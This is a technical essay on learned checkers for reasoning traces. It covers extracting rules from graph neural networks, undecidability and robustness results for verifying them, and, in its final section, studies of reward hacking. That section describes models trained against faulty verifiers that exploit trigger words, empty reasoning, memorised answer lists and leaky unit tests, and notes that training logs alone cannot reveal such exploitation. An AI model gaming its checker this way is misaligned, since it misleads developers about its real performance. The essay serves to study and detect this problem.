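The 2025 paper also shows how little structure these rules can capture. Suppose a network takes the largest value among neighbours and follows the rule "if x supports z and z supports y, then x indirectly supports y". It must then also follow a looser rule, "if x supports something and something supports y, then x indirectly supports y", where the two middle steps can be different. In a trace, that would connect many unrelated steps. Tena Cucala and colleagues had already noted that one round of rules can't express *reachability*, which is whether a chain of links of any length leads from one node to another. Finding a cycle depends on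 reachability, so these rules can't replace the deletion procedure.

For many of these networks, testing every rule in a finite but enormous set would in principle produce a complete equivalent program. The experiments tested only rules with one or two conditions, so the resulting lists are faithful to the model but probably incomplete.

### Taking the mean

Many GNNs average the values of a node's neighbours instead of adding them. In these networks, positive weights are not enough to ensure monotonicity. If the small network multiplied 0.6 by the *share* of a step's supporters that are checked, a step whose only supporter is checked would score 0.6, but adding an unchecked supporter would lower the score to 0.3.

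In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) work out which monotonic rules a mean-aggregation network can follow. Adding enough unchecked supporters to a node can bring the average as close to zero as we like, so a rule that depends on a checked supporter can hold on every graph only if it also holds for a supporter of any kind. This leaves rules that depend only on the node's own properties and whether it has a link of a given type. A mean-aggregation network may also have no equivalent program, because it can test whether at least half of a node's neighbours have some property, which first-order logic can't express.

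The researchers trained five networks of each kind per dataset. LUBM contains data about universities, and its task is to classify nodes, for example as courses or professors. The rule counts are averages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Rules with conditions | Rules without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
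| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

On WN-sym, the restricted averaging networks were perfectly accurate but had almost no model-faithful rules. The planted rules have the form R(x, y) → R(y, x), which these networks can't follow on every graph. The clamped summing networks of 2024 followed all of them. Morris and Horrocks suggest that summing or taking the largest value may be better than averaging when provable rules matter.

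A model-faithful rule can still be constructed for any single prediction by describing everything near the node and limiting how many neighbours the node may have. Such a rule can be unreadable; one on LUBM had 1,914 conditions. Simpler rules explained all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions on that dataset.

### Faithful but absurd

A rule without conditions applies to everything. One rule from LUBM is that everything is a publication, and one from FB237v1 is that any two things that appear together in a fact are siblings. Both are obviously false, but the test proves that the networks follow them. The purpose of the method is to find such rules, which accuracy alone can hide. A network can have 91.5% accuracy and still classify every node as a publication.

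The restriction probably helped create that rule. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, and an ordinary network could use the lack of incoming links as evidence that a node is a publication. A network without negative weights can't do this, because a node with no links or properties gets the lowest possible score. If that score is high enough for "publication", every other node's score is too.

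Other rules are wrong in less obvious ways. The rules from LUBM include "anyone who advises a student is an associate professor" and the same rule with "assistant professor" instead. A reader who knew little about universities might accept either one. A list of rules also describes only the network it came from, and another training run on the same data may give a different list.

Removing a false rule from the list does not change the network, which still applies that rule. The developer has to either retrain the network or replace it with the rules that a person has approved. In the second case, the checker no longer contains a learned model and covers only what those rules cover.

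### Could this work for reasoning traces?

The experiments in these studies use knowledge graphs, not reasoning traces. The theory assumes that every input is a yes-or-no fact, and Tena Cucala and colleagues see no natural way to describe the network in logic without this assumption. Text embeddings, which carried most of the predictive information in Jaulmes and Alam's experiments, are not such facts. Someone would have to replace them with facts such as "this step states a price", most likely by asking a language model, and the proof would not cover the language model's mistakes.

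Whether a step follows from the accepted steps is a monotonic property, but whether a whole trace is acceptable is not. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. But suppose a network accepts a repaired version of the notebook trace, and the model then adds a seventh step saying that the bill was 15 dollars. The longer trace contradicts itself, yet a monotonic network must still accept it, because new facts can't lower its output.

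Training the network to flag faults instead would solve part of this problem. A contradiction between two steps remains in the graph however many steps follow. A model-faithful rule of the form "this pattern, so flag the trace" would also be more useful than one about acceptance, since it would guarantee that the checker never passes a graph with that pattern. But some faults disappear as the trace grows. A new arrow from a premise can support a step that had none, and reasoning models often withdraw their own mistakes. A designer could train one monotonic output for support and another for contradiction, then write a rule by hand that requires support and forbids contradiction. That would probably handle many cases, although withdrawn mistakes would need another exception. The closest test of this difficulty is the planted rules with exceptions, where clamping lowered accuracy by more than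 20 points.

### Rules that are learned and then approved

Some learned rules describe data rather than a neural network. AnyBURL finds rules by taking random walks through a knowledge graph, then scores each rule on a sample of walks that fit its conditions (*Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, 2026). A high score means that the rule usually holds in the data, but it doesn't prove anything about new data or about any GNN trained on the same graph.

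Other methods start from a trained network but do not prove that the rules agree with it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) finds a minimal set of features that is enough to determine each prediction, trains decision trees on these sets and reads rules from the trees. It reports high fidelity, which is the measured rate at which the rules agree with the network. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) criticises the published rules for another network, LogiX-GIN, because a person had to guide how they were inferred and summarised.

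If a person or a solver approves each rule before use, the learned model only proposes rules, as in proof search with Lean, and any guarantee depends on the approval. A solver can approve a rule only against a formal specification, so a person has to approve something like the claim about sales tax. At ten seconds each, the 13,640 one-condition rules from the clamped networks on FB237v1 would take about 38 hours to read.

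## Proving a property of the learned checker itself

A program can check whether a rule holds for every possible graph if the GNN has no negative weights. Most trained GNNs aren't restricted in this way, so proving something about them takes other methods, and for some questions no general method can exist.

### Three statements

Let f be a trained GNN that accepts or rejects a whole dependency graph. A developer might want to prove three things about it:

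| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| No circular argument passes | For every graph G, if f accepts G, then G has no cycle |
| Names do not matter | For every graph G and every renaming π of its steps, f(π(G)) = f(G) |
| Small edits do not matter | For a given graph G and every G′ that differs from it by at most Δ arrows, f(G′) = f(G) |

The third statement has to be about a given graph. If it held for all graphs, even with Δ = 1, f would be useless because it would give the same verdict on every graph with the same steps, since we can turn any of them into any other by changing one arrow at a time. The third statement can also conflict with the first. Suppose f accepts a graph with an arrow from step 1 to step 2. Adding an arrow from step 2 to step 1 creates a cycle, so f should reject the new graph. The developer therefore has to specify which arrows may change without affecting the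 verdict.

The second statement needs no proof about the trained weights. A GNN adds up the values of each node's neighbours, averages them or takes the largest, and the order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) point out in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* that the output therefore depends only on the graph's structure and features. Training cannot break this property, but including each step's number among its features can. Rounding can also break it, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (1 + 10^17) − 10^17 gives 0, while 1 + (10^17 − 10^17) gives 1. Adding the values in a fixed order, such as from smallest to largest, solves this.

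### A puzzle that no program can always solve

Checking the first statement is a problem of *output reachability*, which asks whether any permitted input leads to a given output. Here the permitted inputs are graphs with a cycle and the output is "accept". Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can answer all such questions correctly for GNNs that classify whole graphs, if the graphs can be any size and their labels are expressive enough. Their GNNs add up the values of neighbouring nodes, apply ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and add up the values of all the nodes at the end.

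Their proof relies on *Post's Correspondence Problem*, a puzzle with tiles that have one word at the top and another at the bottom. The player has to lay tiles in a row, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same word. Sälzer and Lange give this example:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The order 1, 3, 1, 2 solves it. The top reads aab-ba-aab-b and the bottom aa-bb-aa-abb, and both spell aabbaaabb. A program can try every row of one tile, then every row of two, and so on, and it will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the program may run forever. Mathematicians have proved that no program can correctly tell, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists.

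Sälzer and Lange turn any set of tiles into a GNN in three stages:

1. They represent a solution as a graph. Two chains of nodes spell the top and bottom words, with one node per letter. Links between nodes in the same position join the chains like the rungs of a ladder, and extra nodes mark where each tile begins.
2. They write conditions that only such graphs can meet. Most of these compare a node's label with the sum of its neighbours' labels. For example, the nodes in a chain are numbered, and twice the number of a middle node must equal the sum of the numbers on either side. A node numbered 5 between 4 and 6 passes.
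3. They build a GNN that tests the conditions. To test x ≤ 3, it computes ReLU(ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 4)), which is 0 if x is at most 3 and rises to 1 as x goes from 3 to 4. No test gives a negative result, so failures cannot cancel out, and the total is 0 only if every test passes.

This GNN outputs 0 for some graph exactly when the tiles have a solution. An algorithm that could always determine whether a GNN ever outputs 0 would therefore solve Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

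Limiting each node to four links does not help, because the ladder and its extra nodes need no more than that. Asking only about graphs with a cycle does not help either, since any two neighbouring rungs already form one.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every GNN, but many individual GNNs are easy to verify. For example, a GNN that rejects everything never accepts a circular argument. A search through larger and larger graphs will find a counterexample if one exists. But if none exists, the search never ends, and no other method can confirm the absence of a counterexample for every such GNN.

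### Which restriction makes the difference

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the question is decidable for GNNs that score a single node, if each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours and the conditions on the input concern only nodes within a fixed distance. A GNN with k layers uses information from at most k links away, and for any such neighbourhood there is a tree of depth k that gives the same score. Because the number of neighbours is limited, there are only finitely many trees, and for each one an algorithm can rewrite the GNN as an ordinary neural network and use existing methods to check whether any labels produce the output in question.

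The proof needs both restrictions. Without a limit on neighbours, there are infinitely many trees. If the GNN adds up all the nodes at the end, its output depends on the whole graph, and the problem is undecidable even with four neighbours per node.

The algorithm is also far from practical. If each node has at most four neighbours, it has 70 trees to examine for a GNN with two layers, 82,251 for three layers and about 210 trillion for four. It also cannot help with circular arguments. Adding a separate cycle elsewhere in a graph does not affect a node's score, so if a GNN of this kind accepts a step in the original graph, it also accepts that step in the graph with the cycle.

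Later researchers restricted the GNN's arithmetic instead. *Truncated ReLU* works like ReLU but never exceeds 1. Benedikt and colleagues study GNNs in which each node has a fixed number of yes-or-no features, called colours. They prove that if such a GNN uses truncated ReLU and its weights are all fractions, each layer can produce only finitely many values. For example, if every supporting step adds 1/4 to a score, the score can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, however many supporting steps there are. This lets them translate the GNN into a logical formula that counts neighbours.

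*Quantised* GNNs store numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study them in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) add sums over the whole graph in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*. The construction based on Post's problem fails for quantised GNNs because the numbers on a long enough chain would exceed the largest number they can store.

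*Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) settled another case, in which a GNN can sum over neighbours and over the whole graph, but not in the same layer. The table summarises these results on whether a GNN accepts at least one node in some graph, with no limit on the graph's size.

| Arithmetic | What each node receives | Result |
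|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | Sums over neighbours | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Ordinary ReLU | Sums over neighbours, following arrows one way | Decidable, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Ordinary ReLU | Sums over neighbours, following arrows both ways | Undecidable |
| Truncated ReLU | Sums over neighbours (both ways) and the whole graph, in the same layer | Undecidable |
| Truncated ReLU | The same sums, in separate layers | Decidable, exact complexity unknown |
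| Quantised | Sums over neighbours | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| Quantised | Sums over neighbours and the whole graph | Decidable, NEXPTIME-complete |

Every known algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. A NEXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Whether a problem is decidable can also depend on whether the graph's edges are directed. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), one logic that counts both neighbours and nodes in the whole graph is NEXPTIME-complete for directed graphs but undecidable for undirected ones.

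The 2026 result is the most relevant to a checker of whole traces, because designers usually sum over the whole graph only in the last layer. Sälzer and Lange's undecidable GNNs did this too, so the difference must come from truncated ReLU and the finite number of colours. Text embeddings do not meet the finite-colour condition, just as they did not fit the monotonic GNNs.

### Too many small graphs

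Limiting the size of the graphs makes these questions decidable, since a program could in principle try every graph with a finite set of possible labels. But the number of graphs grows too fast for this. If a(n) is the number of acyclic graphs on n named steps, with a(0) = 1, then

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) · C(n, k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · a(n−k), summed over k from 1 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from n. The formula works because every acyclic graph has at least one step with no incoming arrow. For three steps, it gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. The last column below contains all the other graphs, leaving out arrows from a step to itself.

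| Steps | Acyclic graphs | Graphs with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 39 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 1,019,295 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 1,069,960,321 |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 | 4,396,907,731,839 |

To prove by brute force that a GNN accepts no circular argument of seven steps, a program has to try every graph in the last column. At a million graphs per second, this takes 51 days. Adding one yes-or-no feature per step multiplies the number of graphs by 2^7 and raises the time to about 18 years. Ten features per step multiply the original number by 2^70. The program can skip graphs that differ only in the names of their steps, but this reduces the number by at most a factor of 5,040. Real traces often have dozens or hundreds of steps.

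Solvers can avoid trying every graph separately, but Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that finding an accepted graph with at most N nodes is NP-complete. They also built a prototype that translates a trained GNN into C code for an existing program verifier. Its running time rose sharply when they moved from one-node to two-node graphs.

### Certifying one graph at a time

The third statement is easier to prove because it concerns only the graphs close to a given one. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) defines it by letting an attacker add or remove certain *fragile* arrows, up to a set number of changes. A GNN is *robust* at a node if no permitted combination of changes alters the node's class. Deciding this is NP-complete in general, even for a fixed GNN.

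The tool RobLight computes upper and lower bounds on each node's values, layer by layer, that hold for all permitted changes. Suppose a step's score is the sum of its supporters' values, which are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and an attacker may delete up to two arrows. At least three supporters remain, so the score is at least 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. This one calculation shows that the score stays above a threshold of 0.5 for all 16 possible combinations of deletions. When the bounds do not settle the verdict, RobLight picks an uncertain arrow and repeats the calculation once with it and once without it. In the worst case, each additional uncertain arrow doubles the work.

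Earlier tools passed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver and could handle only very small GNNs, with about three layers. Lu and colleagues report that their method performs significantly better. One of their test graphs, CiteSeer, has 3,312 nodes, but the task is to classify one node at a time, and a three-layer GNN uses only the nodes within three links of that node. Their two datasets for classifying whole graphs average about 18 and 33 nodes per graph. QwQ-32B's traces for competition mathematics averaged more than ten times as many steps as these graphs have nodes.

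*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, by Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), describes a verifier that also covers changes to the nodes' features. It was the first exact verifier for GNNs in which each node takes the average or the maximum of its neighbours' values.

Such a certificate would help a reasoning checker deal with errors in drawing the graph. If adding up to two of the doubtful arrows provably never changes the verdict, then missing up to two of them cannot have affected it. However, the certificate does not show that the verdict is right, because a GNN that accepts everything is also perfectly robust.

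### No formula for valid reasoning

Each of these methods needs an exact statement to prove. Chernobrovkin and colleagues distinguish three ways to compare a GNN with a formula. *Necessity* means that everything the GNN accepts satisfies the formula, *sufficiency* means that the GNN accepts everything that satisfies the formula, and *consistency* means that the GNN accepts at least one thing that satisfies it. In one of their examples, a GNN learns to recognise dogs in a graph of people and animals. They propose verifying that everything it recognises is an animal (necessity) and that it can recognise a dog with three legs (consistency). They do not propose verifying that it recognises only dogs, and the example has no formula that defines a dog.

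The same difficulty applies to "this reasoning is valid". For reasoning in prose, the only standard is a competent reader's judgement, which no program can evaluate. If someone wrote a complete formula for good reasoning that a program could evaluate, a developer could apply it to each trace directly and would need a learned checker only for speed. The properties left to prove about a learned checker are therefore side conditions, comparable to "every dog is an animal".

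There is still a good case for proving these properties. A proof also covers any graph that a language model might discover while training against the checker. A failed proof attempt can produce a specific graph that the checker gets wrong, which a developer can add to the training data.

The circular argument in steps 4 and 5 of the notebook trace violates the first statement. That statement is usually false for an ordinary GNN, so we cannot expect to prove it. As in the earlier example, a GNN that accepts a long chain usually also accepts a shorter chain beside a ring. Chernobrovkin and colleagues prove that their formulas can express only what a GNN can compute, so their language cannot state the condition for graphs of every size. Running the deletion procedure before the GNN guarantees the property without any proof about the GNN.

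The sum of dollars and pens in step 2 is a better candidate. If every quantity has a yes-or-no feature for its unit, the condition "no accepted graph adds dollars to a count" concerns only a step and its neighbours. The logics for GNNs with truncated ReLU or fixed-width numbers can express it, and an algorithm can in principle decide whether the GNN satisfies it. But a unit rule already rejects every such sum with far less work, and both the rule and the proof depend on correct unit labels.

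No formula captures what is wrong with the claim about sales tax in step 3, because a rule against unsupported steps would also reject common knowledge. A developer could prove a weaker property, such as that marking a step as unsupported never turns a rejection into an acceptance. That would rule out an absurd checker, but the developer would still need a way to decide whether step 3 should be marked as unsupported.

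So the side conditions cover at most two of the three faults, and hand-written rules catch both without a proof about the GNN. Proofs are more useful for robustness, which depends on the GNN's verdicts on several graphs and so cannot be enforced by a rule that checks one graph at a time. Suppose a GNN gives step 3 a score of 0.2, and the developer worries that the drawing program missed an arrow into it. Only five other steps could be the source, so five more runs of the GNN will show whether one missed arrow would raise the score above the threshold. If three arrows could be missing anywhere in a trace of 400 steps, there are more than 600 trillion combinations, too many to test one by one, and the developer would need a robustness verifier that can handle graphs of that size.

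## Testing the checker against models that learn to satisfy it

Developers usually test a checker on traces from models that have never received its verdicts. But training or selection with the checker favours any reasoning it accepts, including reasoning it accepts by mistake.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, half of them correct, and the checker accepts all 500 correct traces and 25 of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 5%. If training then eliminates every kind of trace the checker rejects and leaves the others in their old proportions, only 25 in 525 traces, or 4.8%, will be wrong. But the checker will accept all the wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate will be 100%. On harder questions, the model might start with ten correct traces and the same 25 accepted errors, and after the same training 71% of its traces would be wrong. Training can also shift the proportions, especially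 if the accepted errors are easier to produce than correct work.

In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model in training can learn to produce the errors. They also cite evidence that a checker can get worse even if nobody trains against it. One checker without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a stronger one.

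### How errors scale the training signal

Training on a checker's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes several traces for each question. An accepted trace gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward to get the trace's *advantage*. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

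Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, *b* the false rejection rate and *w* the share of wrong traces. A correct trace earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The average over all traces is

(1 − w)(1 − b) + wa = (1 − b) − w(1 − a − b).

Subtracting this from the two rewards gives the average advantages, where J = 1 − a − b:

| | Perfect checker | Checker with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | w | J × w |
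| Wrong trace | −(1 − w) | −J × (1 − w) |

The errors therefore multiply the whole signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last column assumes that half the traces are wrong.

| Checker | False acceptance | False rejection | J | Advantage of a correct trace |
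|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.500 |
| Hand-written rule | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0.448 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 0.251 |

The language model's signal is 56% as strong as the rule's. Many training programs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, but that hardly changes the comparison here.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict how the share of wrong traces changes over time:

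dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model produces both right and wrong traces, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong traces die out. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, wrong traces take over. A checker with a J of 0.5 should therefore lead to the same result as a perfect one, only more slowly.

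In Rad and colleagues' experiments on Python programming, the direction did change at J = 0. But training runs are finite, so slow learning can result in a worse model at the end. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

### Random errors

The formula for J is most useful when errors are random, meaning that every wrong trace has the same chance of being accepted and every correct trace has the same chance of being rejected. Models can learn despite many such errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. J was then 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed the rewards for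 50% of the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

Other models may be less tolerant of wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Qwen models may also have an unusual advantage on MATH-500. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on it after training with random rewards. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, so it had probably seen many of them before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

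*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance on programming problems. The best reward during training was 0.892 with false acceptance and false rejection rates both at 5%, 0.851 with both at 40%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. Nearly all of these peaks come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The results also do not settle which error is worse. The peak was 0.878 with 50% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped.

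### Errors a model can learn to trigger

J is an average over all wrong traces, which can hide an important difference between them. Suppose half of a model's traces are correct, 45% are wrong and rejected, and 5% are wrong but contain a feature that always makes the checker accept them. The false acceptance rate is 10%, so J is 0.9. The average reward is 0.55, which gives these advantages:

- Correct traces: +0.45
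- Wrong traces that the checker rejects: −0.55
- Wrong traces with the feature: +0.45

The average wrong trace has an advantage of −0.45, as the formula predicts. But training reinforces one in ten wrong traces as strongly as correct ones. This kind of false acceptance is *exploitable* if the model can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one fault at a time to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained two models with each faulty checker and measured accuracy on 500 new problems.

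| Fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

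Training Qwen against a checker with a single exploitable fault reduced its accuracy from 20.6% to 0.6%. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 3.4 points. Rejecting correct answers in one format did almost no harm because the models learned to avoid that format.

The two words had different effects because the models also adopted the style of working that usually came with each word. Word A went with ordinary, mostly correct solutions, while word B went with a style that usually produced a wrong answer. Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the word.

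The result also depends on how common the feature is before training. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, two of which had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. The first phrase appeared in 5.9% of outputs before training, and its run ended with a true reward of 0.89, close to normal. The second appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and its run ended with a true reward of 0.02.

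The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the training results. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. Fewer wrong answers could pass than with the two-sided version, but the training results were worse, especially for OLMo. The faults were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, so the experiments do not show how often real checkers have exploitable faults.

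### Why the training record isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot detect exploitation from the logs alone. The proof compares two cases with the same model and the same checker, where every accepted trace is correct in the first case and some are wrong in the second. The checker gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the training program makes the same updates. The logs therefore have the same probability distribution, and any alarm that uses only the logs goes off equally often in both cases.

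The proof does not rule out detection by someone who reads the traces, because a reader has extra knowledge about what is correct. Moya and colleagues call such a check an *audit*. They tested its value with a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules and a checker that examined only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

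The researchers then audited accepted answers and used the results to adjust training. The adjustment makes the wrong answers found by audits less likely without changing how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, so in theory the probability removed from wrong answers goes to correct ones. The final answers were 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% correct when a quarter were. The researchers had made the fault easy to exploit, and their auditor, unlike a person reading long arguments, made no mistakes.

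### Rewarding individual steps

A language model can learn to exploit a checker even when the checker scores every step of the reasoning rather than only the answer. A model trained to score steps is called a *process reward model*. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of them to train a small language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the first, Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

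To see how much of the gain depended on wording, they had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The remaining 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy was still close to zero. In an earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed scores by only 0.02 on average, but that test used a larger Skywork model. Some of the 43% may therefore be an effect that rephrasing any text has on the smaller model's scores.

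The second process reward model was trained to find the first wrong step. The language model soon got perfect scores by making no mathematical claims, and the language model's accuracy fell to zero. Many hand-written rules have the same weakness. An empty trace passes rules against cycles and against adding mismatched units, so a developer also has to require that the trace answers the question.

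Models can also exploit the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some step-based rewards led models to write more and more steps, while another led them to put everything into one. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit video with software tools. After the 30th training update, its reward for individual actions kept rising while its reward for finished work fell. It ran out of room before delivering a result in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for a model rewarded only for results. Phasing out the step reward between updates 20 and 30 mostly solved this. The average score across three kinds of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 when training rewarded only results, so the step reward added little.

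### Rules that test a stand-in

Models can also exploit exact rules if the rules test something easier than the real goal. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule that explains which trains go east and which go west, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the output gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle. Some models passed by listing the directions without stating any rule.

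The researchers detected this by renaming all the trains and cars and testing the same output again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They found 498 such shortcuts, 458 of them in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as models without this kind of training, used none.

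Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that training on a checker caused the shortcuts. The researchers therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the results after renaming, and kept growing. With a checker that renamed the objects first, the gap stayed near zero. The original checker had applied its specification correctly, but the specification didn't require the model to find a general rule.

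Unit tests have a similar gap. They compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on selected inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody included. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi measured where a real set of tests accepted wrong programs, then trained a model on that set. They report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The false acceptances did not become more common over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit them.

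A more intensive search can find such gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair tasks. In the audit, an automated attacker with several attempts at each task found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. With only one attempt at each, it succeeded on 18.4%.

### Where a graph checker could fail

None of the checkers that Gupta and Joshi describe scores a dependency graph. The closest tests used LCoT2Tree and CoT2Graph to choose among attempts, but the models that wrote those attempts had not trained against the score. It is therefore still unknown how well a learned graph property would keep working once models train against it.

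Models trained to satisfy the checker may well learn to exploit it. Some scores use the number of steps and arrows, which a model can easily change, as *ScalePRM* found for step rewards. CoT2Graph also relies on a language model to label its arrows, and language models that judge text have often been exploitable.

A model could also learn to exploit mistakes in drawing the graph, even if the rule is sound. Suppose the program that draws the graph tends to miss backward arrows in text written in a certain style. Under a "no cycles" rule, the model would earn the same reward for writing circular arguments in that style as for avoiding them, so a growing share of the circular arguments it still writes could pass.

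### A test procedure

A developer can start before training by comparing the checker with a stricter one. For a graph checker, the stricter version could use a hand-drawn graph. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the *exploit-candidate rate* as the share of outputs that the first checker accepts and the stricter one rejects. A person should label a sample of these outputs, because the stricter checker may be wrong. A rate of zero applies only to the outputs tested.

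Once training begins, the most important test is to label new random samples at regular intervals, from both accepted and rejected traces. Here are some invented results, with 100 traces of each kind labelled at each point:

| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of 1,000 traces | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong among 100 accepted traces | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong among 100 rejected traces | 95 | 90 |
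| Estimated false acceptance rate | 5% | 50% |
| Estimated false rejection rate | 5% | 1.2% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Estimated share of correct traces | 50% | 82% |

The false acceptance rate has risen tenfold even though the model has improved a great deal, because training has removed mostly the errors that the checker catches. The developer should worry if acceptance keeps rising while the share of correct traces stalls or falls. A stall suggests that the model has little left to learn from the checker, and a fall suggests that the model is exploiting it. Samples of 100 reveal only large changes, since five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

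The developer can also run an independent checker throughout training without using its verdicts as rewards. If the two checkers disagree more and more, as happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker, the model has probably found a fault in the one used for rewards. If they keep agreeing, both may have the same fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained against one language-model judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard.

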